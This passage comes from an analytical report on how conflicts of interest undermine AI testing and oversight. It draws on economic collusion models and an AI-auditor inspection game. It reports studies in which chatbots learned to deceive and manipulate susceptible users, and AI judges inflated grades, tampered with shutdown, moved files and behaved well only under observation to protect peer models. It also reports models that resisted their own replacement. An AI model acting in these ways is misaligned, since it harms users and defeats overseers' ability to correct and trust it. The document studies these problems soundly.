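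A developer eager to deploy can therefore excuse the AI's behavior on both kinds of test as a mistake. The developer can claim that an AI that writes insecure code in a safety test meant no harm, and that one that fails at a cyberattack isn't dangerous.

### Repairing and retesting until the result is clean

A developer whose AI fails a test will usually change something and test again. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows why it matters what the developer changes. In its example, 10% of attempts to train an AI produce an aligned one, and 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test.

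Suppose the developer discards every AI that fails and trains a new one by a different method. Out of 100 attempts, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned AIs would pass, so an AI that passes is 50% likely to be aligned. Suppose instead that the developer trains the AI to pass the test, and that a small change is enough to hide its misalignment. The post estimates that a passing AI is then still only about 10% likely to be aligned, because training has mostly made detectable misalignment undetectable. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the assumptions, the 10% is a judgement about the effects of training.

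Starting again therefore preserves the test's value. But only 18% of attempts pass, so the developer would need five or six complete training runs on average. A verdict payoff makes the quicker repair more attractive, and a record that reads only "passed after retesting" doesn't show which method the developer used.

Fresh attempts might also be less useful than the example suggests. A commenter on the post objects to the assumption that each method has an independent 10% chance of working. If alignment is so difficult that no available method works, every AI that passes is a misaligned one that the test missed. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that training on some tests can be worthwhile as long as developers hold others in reserve.

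*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* describes an experiment in which selection led digital organisms to exploit a test without any planning on their part. Researchers wanted to prevent fast replication, so they checked replication rates during particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly at all other times.

Repair has a similar effect because it removes the faults that evaluators recognise and leaves those that the tests miss. Any faults that the evaluators explain away also survive, however many rounds of testing the AI goes through.

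Repeating a test can mislead even when the AI hasn't changed. If a misaligned AI has an independent 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If the developer reports only the pass, an AI that passes this way is about 15% likely to be aligned, compared with 50% for one that passed on its only attempt.

### What a rule fixed in advance has to cover

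Someone might reply that the developer's stake doesn't matter if a rule fixed before testing decides whether to deploy. The company in the coding example already has such a rule, which bars deployment after any defection. If nobody can override the rule, the verdict payoff can't change the decision.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, show that a developer who commits to a testing rule can both catch misaligned AIs and restrain the ones that reach deployment. Without that commitment, testing is useful only if the AI can't reliably tell tests from real use.

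An extension of the simple game with one test and one deployment shows that a stake makes commitment more valuable. Suppose a misaligned AI can't tell the test from deployment and gains nothing from complying. If failing the test always leads to rejection, the AI does best to defect half the time. After a failure, the evaluator knows that the AI is misaligned but still expects it to comply half the time, so deploying it is worth 0.5 − 0.5 + *b* = *b*. An evaluator with any verdict payoff would therefore rather deploy the AI than enforce the rejection.

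An AI that expects this will defect more often. In equilibrium, it defects with probability (1 + *b*)/2, and the evaluator deploys it after a failure with probability *b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 0.6, the AI defects 80% of the time and the evaluator deploys it after 37.5% of failures. A binding rule would bring the defection rate back to 50%.

But the rule has to specify what counts as a failure. If the evaluator decides whether a security hole is a defection or a mistake, *q* is unchanged and the company can follow its rule and still deploy a misaligned AI. A rule that counted every security hole would remove this discretion, but would reject almost any useful coding assistant. A limit on the total number of holes, including those with innocent explanations, would be more practical. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the rule also has to specify how hard the evaluators must try to get a high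 score.

If a developer can retest, the approval rule must account for repeated attempts. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes approval rules with any-time validity, which remain reliable however often the applicant tests. The regulator keeps a running score that can't rise on average if the product fails the standard, and approves the product if the score reaches a preset level. If the score starts at 1 and the level is 20, an inadequate product has at most a 5% chance of ever being approved. That limit holds across repeated attempts only if every result enters the score, including results from versions the developer abandoned.

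Someone therefore has to see the failed attempts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine training runs and deployed models as well as the final version. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies report dangerous-capability results from before and after they add safety measures, which would show what those measures changed.

The pass mark also has to reflect what the applicant stands to gain. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), every provider with a non-compliant model will apply if the chance of wrongly passing exceeds the cost of applying divided by the reward for approval. If applying costs $1 million and approval is worth $50 million, a test that wrongly passes 5% of non-compliant models will attract all of their providers, because each application brings an expected reward of $2.5 million. The error rate would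 have to be below 2% to deter them.

Finally, the developer must be unable to abandon the rule when it becomes inconvenient. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that evidence too technical to persuade most people could still trigger a well-enforced commitment made earlier, perhaps even a legally binding contract. Someone would still have to judge whether the evidence met the contract's terms, and that person could also have a stake in the answer.

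## A principal, an auditor and an AI

A rule fixed in advance still needs someone to apply it, and a hospital that can't judge software itself has to hire someone who can. Economists have studied this arrangement for decades. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) describes an organisation with three levels: an agent who does the work, a supervisor who learns how well the agent does it, and a principal who pays them both. The paper applies this to foremen who watch workers for a manager, defence officials who watch contractors for a government, and advisers who recommend PhD students to the economics profession.

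In its main example, the principal sees only that the goods arrive, while a production engineer samples a worker's pieces and counts the faulty ones. The engineer can report fewer faulty pieces than the sample contained, but not more, because the worker would demand to see them.

If the engineer and the worker can't secretly exchange anything, the principal can get the truth by paying the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can cut the worker's pay when the sample contains more faults.

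This scheme fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. The worker will pay for a lower count, and an engineer on a fixed wage has no reason to refuse. Tying the engineer's wage to the report doesn't help, because the two can choose whichever report brings in the most money overall and split the proceeds. In this extreme case the engineer's reports are worthless, and the principal does better without an engineer. Tirole adds that a principal who later sees some sign of true quality can recover some of the engineer's usefulness by making the engineer's pay depend on it.

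The payments are seldom cash, because the principal could use cash as evidence. A foreman who covers for the workers gets a shop without strikes or complaints. Defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can claim to have hired them for their talent. Since no court will enforce such bargains, they depend mostly on long relationships. Tirole suggests that this is why organisations move supervisors around, hire outside consultants and use anonymous referees.

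### The price of an honest report

*Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) sets out a later version of Tirole's model, in which the supervisor investigates the agent's costs. Suppose a hospital orders software worth 20 from a contractor. The job costs the contractor either 6 or 10, with equal probability, and only the contractor knows which. If the hospital offers 6, it gets the software half the time and gains 7 on average. If it offers 10, it always gets the software and gains 10. So it offers 10, and a contractor whose cost is 6 keeps the extra 4.

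The hospital can reduce this overpayment by hiring a supervisor. When the cost is low, the supervisor finds proof of it 80% of the time; when the cost is high, there is nothing to find. Events then happen in this order:

1. The contractor learns the cost, and both the contractor and the supervisor learn whether there is proof.
2. The hospital offers contracts that make their pay depend on what they report.
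3. The supervisor offers the contractor a secret deal.
4. All three carry out what they have agreed.

If the supervisor shows the proof, the hospital pays the contractor only 6. The contractor would therefore give up to 4 to keep it hidden. Some of that value gets lost on the way, since a favour is usually worth less to the person who receives it than it costs the person who does it. Let *k* be the amount the supervisor receives for each unit the contractor gives up, and Δ the contractor's loss from an honest report. The supervisor will report honestly if the reward *s* for doing so satisfies

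*s* ≥ *k* × Δ

If *k* is 0.5, the hospital has to offer a reward of 2. Its average total payment is then 9.2, compared with 10 without a supervisor and 8.4 with one who would never take a bribe. The possibility of a bribe halves the saving even though nobody pays one. If *k* is 1, the hospital has to give the supervisor everything it saves on the contractor, so the supervisor is useless to it, like the engineer in the earlier example.

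### Outbidding the stake

An AI that wants a fault hidden could also try to buy an overseer's silence. It has no money of its own, but it could do favours, such as finishing the overseer's other paperwork. If the overseer will lose a launch bonus by reporting the fault, the AI doesn't need to offer anything. Adding this verdict payoff *b* to Tirole's condition gives

*s* ≥ *b* + *k* × Δ

This extension is not in Tirole's or Baliga's work. When the AI offers nothing, the hospital still has to pay at least *b* for an honest report.

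Rewarding a supervisor enough to overcome a stake in the outcome can easily cost more than the information is worth. Suppose the supervisor would lose 2 by reporting that the contractor's costs are low, perhaps because the contractor is also a client. The hospital then has to raise the reward from 2 to 4, which brings its average payment back to 10. If the supervisor stood to lose more than 2, the hospital would do better without the supervisor.

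Tirole's conclusion mentions a stake of this kind that involves no payment. If supervisors decide how closely to watch before the agent starts work, reporting a mistake means admitting that they didn't watch closely enough. Tirole's example is a colonel reporting on his own regiment. The effect would disappear if supervisors chose the level of supervision after the agent had acted. A fault would similarly embarrass an overseer who designed the hospital's monitoring of the AI, but not a reviewer brought in afterwards.

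The standard precautions against bribery don't remove a verdict payoff. Banning gifts and searching for secret deals won't help, because the overseer hasn't made a deal. Replacing the overseer every few months would prevent friendships and stop anyone from having to defend a long series of past approvals, but if the bonus comes with the job, each new overseer has the same stake. Abolishing the bonus is simpler. Where the stake comes from outside the hospital, such as an overseer's hopes of a job with the developer, the hospital's only option may be to outbid it.

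### Evidence that can't be forged

A reward for reporting faults is safe only if the overseer can't invent them. Economists call evidence hard if an overseer can hide it but not forge it, and soft if the overseer can report anything. A log showing that the software calculated ten times the correct dose is hard evidence, while an opinion that the code will be difficult to maintain is soft evidence.

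*On monitoring and collusion in hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) studies a supervisor who monitors an agent's effort. It finds that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the evidence is hard. The types of evidence in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) help to show how this can happen. The supervisor in that paper finds good news, bad news or no news about the agent's effort. Suppose the principal pays the agent a bonus only for good news. An agent who slacked gets no bonus whether the supervisor reports the bad news or hides it, so the agent has no reason to pay for silence. Good news would earn the bonus, but the supervisor can't forge hard evidence.

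The same design would work against a verdict payoff. If the hospital installs software unless the overseer reports a fault, an overseer with a launch bonus can earn it by keeping quiet. If the hospital instead requires hard evidence of safety before installing, keeping quiet loses the overseer the bonus. But hard evidence of safety is much rarer than hard evidence of a fault, because a single wrong dose proves a fault, while software that gives one correct dose may still get others wrong.

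With soft evidence, the supervisor's usefulness depends on how much they know. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) models a supervisor who has some information about the agent's costs but doesn't know them exactly. To agree on a joint lie, the supervisor has to bargain with an agent who knows more, and this makes some profitable lies impossible to arrange. The principal can exploit that, so the supervisor is worth having. If the supervisor knows the costs exactly, bargaining is no longer difficult, so the two act as one party and the principal learns nothing from the supervisor. A supervisor with no information is useless too, so the best level of accuracy lies in between.

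An overseer's slight ignorance helps the hospital only by making a secret deal with the AI harder to arrange. It offers no protection against an overseer who passes faulty software to earn a bonus, because that overseer doesn't bargain with the AI. It therefore doesn't follow that hospitals should hire slightly ignorant overseers.

To deal with soft evidence, Baliga has the supervisor and the contractor questioned separately. If their answers differ, neither gets paid. If both say costs are low, the supervisor gets the reward *k* × Δ, and if both say there is no proof of low costs, the contractor gets the higher price. Baliga shows that this can elicit the truth at the same cost as hard evidence. The hospital could question the AI and its overseer in the same way, but it would still have to offer the overseer more than the bonus *b*, because an overseer with a large enough bonus would prefer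 that both say the software is fine.

In Angelucci and Russo's model, the timing of the appointment also matters, because a supervisor with soft evidence is useful only if appointed before the agent chooses how hard to work. The principal promises both of them a reward if the project succeeds, so a supervisor appointed early wants the agent to work hard and has a reason to promise fair treatment. A supervisor appointed after the work is over can no longer affect it, and makes whichever report pays best.

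This conflicts with Tirole's remark about colonels, which favours an overseer who arrives late and has nothing to defend. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the hospital can observe success. The hospital has good reason to appoint the overseer early if it can count dosing errors for a year after installation and pay the overseer accordingly, but if it would never learn of the errors, early appointment mostly gives the overseer something to defend.

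### A game between an AI and its auditor

In the models so far, the supervisor already has the information and only decides whether to share it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. A stake in the verdict can also lead a supervisor to stop looking, without any payment, and the game in Agarwal and colleagues' paper can show how an AI would respond.

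The game has two players, an AI that produces work and an auditor that decides whether to check it. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's work is aligned, meaning that it does what the principal wants, and *c* the probability that the auditor checks it. The AI receives *V* when its work passes, which includes all unchecked work. Misaligned work brings it an extra Ω, perhaps because a plausible wrong answer takes less effort than a correct one. If a check finds the work misaligned, the AI loses *P*. Its average payoff is

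*V* + (1 − *a*)(Ω − *cP*)

The auditor receives *R* for catching misaligned work, loses *F* for a false alarm when the work turns out to be aligned, and pays *K* for each check. Its average payoff is

*c*[(1 − *a*)*R* − *aF* − *K*]

Suppose that the AI gains an extra 2 from misaligned work and loses 10 if it is caught. The auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 2 for a false alarm and loses 1 for each check, so it gains 9 overall from checking misaligned work and loses 3 from checking aligned work.

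Neither player can settle on one action. If the AI's work were always aligned, the auditor would lose 3 on every check and would stop checking. The AI would then gain by misbehaving, which would make checking worthwhile again, and frequent checks would make the AI behave.

The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each player randomises and leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. The auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when its bracket above is zero, and the AI is indifferent when *cP* equals Ω, so

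*a* = (*R* − *K*) / (*R* + *F*)  and  *c* = Ω / *P*

In the example, 75% of the AI's work is aligned and the auditor checks 20% of all its work. Each player's formula contains only the other player's payoffs, so the auditor's payoffs determine how much of the work is aligned, and the AI's payoffs determine how often the auditor checks.

### An auditor who loses by finding faults

To give the auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' game a stake, suppose it loses *b* for each fault it catches, perhaps because the developer whose work it checks also decides whether to rehire it. A bonus of *b* for every delivery that passes would have the same effect. This extension and the figures below are not in the paper.

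The stake reduces the reward for a catch from *R* to *R* − *b*, so the share of aligned work becomes (9 − *b*)/(12 − *b*). The table shows the outcomes for 100 deliveries, assuming every misaligned delivery contains one fault.

| Auditor's loss per fault caught (*b*) | Aligned work | Work checked | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 67% | 20% | 7 | 27 |
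| 6 | 50% | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| 8 | 25% | 20% | 15 | 60 |
| More than 9 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 |

As the stake grows, the AI behaves worse, but the auditor checks just as often. When *b* reaches 9, the auditor no longer has an incentive to check, because its net gain would be zero even if it were certain to catch the AI. Below that value, the principal could not detect the conflict of interest from how often the auditor checks.

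In the model of checking effort introduced at the start, a stake reduced the overseer's effort because the AI produced the same share of unsafe work whatever the overseer did. Here, the AI adapts to how often the auditor checks. An auditor with a stake would like to check less, but the AI would then misbehave more often. The share of faulty work rises until checking is worthwhile again, even for an auditor who dislikes finding faults.

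The number of faults caught is even more misleading. It doubles as *b* goes from 0 to 6, so an auditor with a serious conflict of interest appears more productive than an independent one. The share of checks that find a fault rises from 25% to 50%, which might look like skill at choosing what to check.

The principal could find out by having someone else check a random sample of the work the auditor did not check. If the auditor is good at choosing what to check, this remaining work should contain fewer faults, but in this game it contains just as many.

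The audit rate is a better guide when the AI also makes honest mistakes, because a principal might then notice from it that the auditor had acquired a stake, though not that the stake had grown. An appendix to the paper analyses an AI that sometimes produces the opposite of what it attempts. If this happens 30% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, an auditor without a stake checks everything, because even a well-behaved AI produces enough faults to make that worthwhile. Once *b* passes 2, the audit rate drops to 50% and stays there until *b* reaches about 7.7, while the share of safe work falls from 70% to 30%.

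### Why heavier penalties don't make the AI behave

Suppose a hospital worried about faulty software doubles the AI's loss from getting caught, from 10 to 20. At the old audit rate of 20%, misbehaviour no longer benefits the AI, so it behaves. The auditor then finds nothing, loses 3 on each check and cuts back. With fewer checks, misbehaviour becomes safer for the AI, and the game settles with still 75% of the work aligned but an audit rate of only 10%. Missed faults rise from 20 to 22.5 per 100 deliveries.

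Agarwal and colleagues point out that economists have long known this result as the paradox of penalties. They report that in laboratory experiments with people, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders also responded to it more than the equilibrium predicts. Penalties may therefore work better in practice than in the game.

In this game, the principal does better to change the auditor's rewards instead. If an auditor has a *b* of 6, raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 16 brings aligned work back to 75%. As in Tirole, the principal has to outbid the stake, so it needs to know the stake's size, which it can't infer from the audit rate.

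All these percentages describe an equilibrium that the players may never reach. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this equilibrium is generally unstable, and that the AI's weights may not allow it to behave with the required probabilities. Because AI systems change gradually during training, the players may cycle instead, with good behaviour leading to fewer checks, fewer checks to bad behaviour, and bad behaviour to more checks. An audit rate measured on one day would then depend mostly on where in the cycle the players were. The prediction that a stake leaves the audit rate unchanged is a reason to be cautious about relying on that rate, but it doesn't forecast what a real auditor will do.

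### What happened when two AIs played the game

Because of this instability, Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards during training. They tested the idea with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. One copy, the solver, received a programming problem and either wrote a program or declined. The other, the auditor, saw the program and either wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or declined.

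Training lasted 80 rounds. In each round the researchers trained the solver and then the auditor under the same rewards. An automatic controller then picked the next round's rewards from eight sets, according to how well each had worked on separate problems. It scored the results by the principal's priorities: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a bug the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug nobody noticed.

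At the start, 61.9% of the solver's answers were wrong programs. With the controller, the share fell to 28.6%. In the three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards and one that trained only the solver, the share stayed between 59.8% and 62.2%. The controller's figure is 52% lower than the lowest of these.

Much of the improvement came from the solver learning to decline problems. When the researchers forced it to attempt every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems, so it was declining mostly the right ones. The auditor made fewer catches as the work improved, and in the game with a stake, more catches likewise accompany worse work, so the number of catches is a poor measure of an auditor in both cases.

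The results were weaker on 400 problems from a different benchmark. The solver trained with the controller gave wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained on a simple fixed reward for correctness. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems, and by the principal's priorities it did worse than the untrained model. Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

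The auditor that flagged almost nothing under fixed rewards earned 1 for exposing a bug but lost 2 for an invalid test. It lost nothing for staying silent about a faulty program, so silence became the safer choice as bugs grew rarer.

The experiment doesn't test what happens when the auditor has something to lose by finding faults. The researchers could easily test this by lowering the auditor's reward for a catch. The controller might compensate by choosing sets of rewards that give more for catches, but only because it has tests that show whether each program works. A controller that relied on the auditor's reports would see few faults and conclude that nothing was wrong.

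### Checking the auditor

For work that no test can check, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge everything the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither the AI nor the auditor knows in advance which work the judge will see. If the judge finds a fault that the auditor passed, both the AI and the auditor can lose, so the auditor can't protect itself by not reporting faults.

The penalty for a missed fault can offset the auditor's stake, but it has to be large if reviews are rare. To offset a stake *b* of 6, the expected loss from missing a fault must also be 6. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged work, the penalty for each exposed miss has to be 120, twelve times the reward for a catch. Few human auditors would accept such terms, particularly if they sometimes miss faults by accident. Designers could set this penalty in an AI auditor's reward function, but an AI that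 simply favours other AIs would have a stake that they never set and might not know how to offset.

Agarwal and colleagues add that random review doesn't guarantee good behaviour from the AI. The penalties must also be large enough, and misaligned work must be more likely than aligned work to get a negative verdict. If an auditor flagged harmless work to look busy and let serious faults through, aligned work could become more likely to get a negative verdict, and the AI would then be safer misbehaving.

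They compare their random reviews to a 2012 proposal by the economist David Rahman, who showed that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. The hospital could put a known dosing fault into some deliveries and see whether the auditor reports it. This would expose an auditor who had stopped looking, but it would work less well on one who could recognise the planted faults. Reporting an already known fault doesn't delay a launch or cost a bonus, so the auditor could report every planted fault and leave the real ones unreported, much as an AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

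The judge must have no stake either. A judge who works for the developer may lose as much from a late launch as the auditor does, and random reviews would then expose very little. Tirole makes the same point about countries that set up a special force to watch the police, because someone must then watch the special force.

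## Experiments with users and AI judges who gain from a good rating

Several of the models above predict that an AI will learn what its overseer hopes for and will treat overseers differently. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction with language models, first using simulated users who rate a chatbot's answers, and later AI judges whose verdicts decide whether a model stays in use.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

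Companies that run chatbots can collect ratings from their users for free and train on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when some users reward answers that are bad for them. Other AI models played the users, in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, the user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gives a good rating if the chatbot encourages it.
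- In booking conversations, the user wants a flight or something similar, but the chatbot's booking tool fails. The user can't see the error.
- In advice conversations, the user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it, and may then rate the chatbot more highly.
- In political conversations, the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

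The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked with the chatbot and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and used the new version in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, works with ratings of single answers, whereas standard RLHF uses comparisons between two answers.

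Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging theft, violence and drug use in the therapy conversations. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of what they were considering, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became much more harmful after the same training.

### Finding the 2% who reward harmful answers

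In these first runs, every user rewarded bad answers. That is plausible for bookings, since no user can see the tool's errors, but many people in therapy would prefer honest advice. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Most users had background descriptions implying that they were independent, and they did not reward harmful encouragement. The rest, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, did reward it. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the second group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

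A calculation that is not in the paper shows why such a small minority can be enough. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by *G* with a susceptible user and lowers it by *L* with anyone else. A chatbot that can't tell users apart raises its average rating by encouraging everyone only if the susceptible share exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is half of all users if *G* and *L* are equal. If it recognises susceptible users perfectly, it can encourage only them, which raises its average rating however few there are.

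If the clue is imperfect, the answer depends on how strong it is. If 2% of users are susceptible and *G* equals *L*, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. The simulated users probably gave clues that strong, because the researchers had an AI write the two groups' descriptions from opposite instructions. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. Clues about real users may still be weaker, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations can collect many of them.

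Paid raters are harder to target this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the individual rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Credulous users and users with a stake

These results support the prediction that an AI will learn to recognise overseers who reward bad work and will behave well with the others. They provide weaker support for predictions about an overseer's stake in the verdict, because the 2% differed from other users mainly in being credulous and dependent, and a credulous person may gain nothing from a favourable verdict.

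The therapy users resemble wishful overseers, because they would like to hear that their habit is harmless. But they benefit from the answer rather than from the rating they give, so they have no verdict payoff. They are also their own principals and suffer the harm themselves. The booking users have no stake in a false report. Like the raters who couldn't see suppressed error messages in Lang and colleagues' model, they would give a bad rating if they knew what had happened.

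In the advice conversations, the chatbot first changes the user's circumstances and then gets a better rating. An AI that persuades its overseer to announce a launch date before the review would be using a similar strategy. However, the researchers wrote the enjoyable experience into the simulation, and they describe this part of the set-up as unrealistic.

A more direct test would use two groups of equally credulous users with the same information, and pay only one group for giving good ratings. If the chatbot learned to do worse work for the paid group, credulity couldn't explain the difference.

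### Safety training and AI filters

The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so its safety appeared to have improved more than it had. Even before the safety examples were added, these tests had shown no difference between the chatbot trained with 2% of users susceptible and the original model.

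The second remedy was to have another AI, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

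The filter did not benefit from good ratings, but it could remove only the faults it detected. The chatbot's reward still came from the users, so training favoured whatever pleased them and passed the filter. If the hospital added an independent second reviewer but the AI still needed the approval of an overseer with a launch bonus, training might likewise favour whatever pleased the overseer and got past the reviewer.

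Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot reason in a private scratchpad before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, so a monitor that looked only for openly malicious plans would have found few. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning) and warn that it may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

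### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't measure how much each change contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence about the effect of user ratings than a controlled experiment would be.

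Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI trusted the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then served as evidence that the training had worked, so a fault that users enjoy would look like an improvement at both stages.

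In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who later regret the advice they rated highly, but less with users who keep wanting the same reassurance.

Another option is to have someone other than the developer do the testing. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, including for sycophancy. A competitor doesn't share the developer's interest in a good result, but it may benefit if the model does badly.

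### AI judges that protect another model

An AI judge can act like an overseer with a stake, even without a salary or bonus, if it judges the same work differently depending on what its verdict will lead to. Potter and colleagues reported this kind of behaviour in 2026 and called it peer-preservation. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication from the same year, describes their design and repeats part of their study.

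In these experiments, a model called the critic assesses another AI, its peer, or manages the peer's files. If the critic follows its instructions, the peer is shut down. In one task, the critic grades a year of the peer's financial results, which show steady losses. Company guidelines require a grade of C, which triggers the shutdown, and researchers record whether the critic inflates the grade. In other tasks, they record whether it interferes with the shutdown settings, moves the peer's files to another server or behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching.

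The critic also receives a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of ten, which summarises how well it has worked with the peer in the past. In the replication, five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash) favoured their peers at every score, and more so at higher scores.

The size of the effect is less certain. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini with the same set-up. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

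Training can change the form of the behaviour without making it much rarer. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 15.1% after the last. Meanwhile, the rate of moving the peer's files fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, and the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, notes that models often protect their peers without an explicit incentive. An inflated grade could be an honest mistake, since a critic might take a high trust score as evidence that the peer does good work. But such a mistake wouldn't explain why a critic moves the peer's files or interferes with its shutdown, because neither involves judging the peer's work.

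The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected humans about as much as AIs, which counts against the idea that these judges are especially loyal to other AIs. A reluctance to get anyone fired or shut down would explain the results better. If so, a hospital might make its AI judge more honest by separating the reporting of a fault from the decision about consequences for whoever caused it.

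### Judging a replacement for itself

A model's own survival is a more obvious possible stake. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model judged the same scores twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement.

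The measure was how often a model recommended keeping the old system when in the first role but installing the new one when in the second. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. GPT-5.2 did it in 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. Models often invented switching costs in the first role and dismissed the same costs in the second. The inconsistency was greatest when the new system was only slightly better, much as people's wishful thinking grew when the patterns became harder to see.

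Some reluctance to switch is reasonable, so the researchers added a neutral role in which the model compared two systems unrelated to it. Neutral judges also tended to keep the old system when the difference was small. But when models judged as the replacement, their judgements consistently followed the neutral ones, while the most biased models, judging as the system in use, agreed with the neutral judgements weakly or not at all. Most of the bias therefore came from models resisting their own replacement.

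This design holds the evidence fixed and changes whom the verdict affects, as a test for a stake should. One weakness is that the prompt assigns the roles, so a model may argue for itself because it is playing a part. Another is that a model can get a low score by always giving way. When the researchers used real model names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with worse results.

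### Self-preference and shared mistakes

AI judges often choose their own answers over those of other models, even when their own are worse. Some of these choices may be due to chance rather than a conflict of interest, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a good solution to it, and will then sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of the effect this explains. For each question on which the judge had given the worse answer, they found another model that had also done worse than the same competitor. They then replaced the judge's answer with the other model's and asked the judge to choose again. If *s*(own) is the probability that the judge picks its own poor answer over the better one, and *s*(other) is the probability that it picks the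 other model's poor answer, the real self-preference is

*s*(own) − *s*(other)

They applied this correction to the methods of four earlier papers. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference those methods had measured, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, picked its own wrong answers to reading questions with an average probability of 33.5%, but picked other models' wrong answers even more often. But on a set of open-ended questions, Gemma-2-9B picked its own worse answers with a probability of 43.5%, and about 23 percentage points of this remained after the correction.

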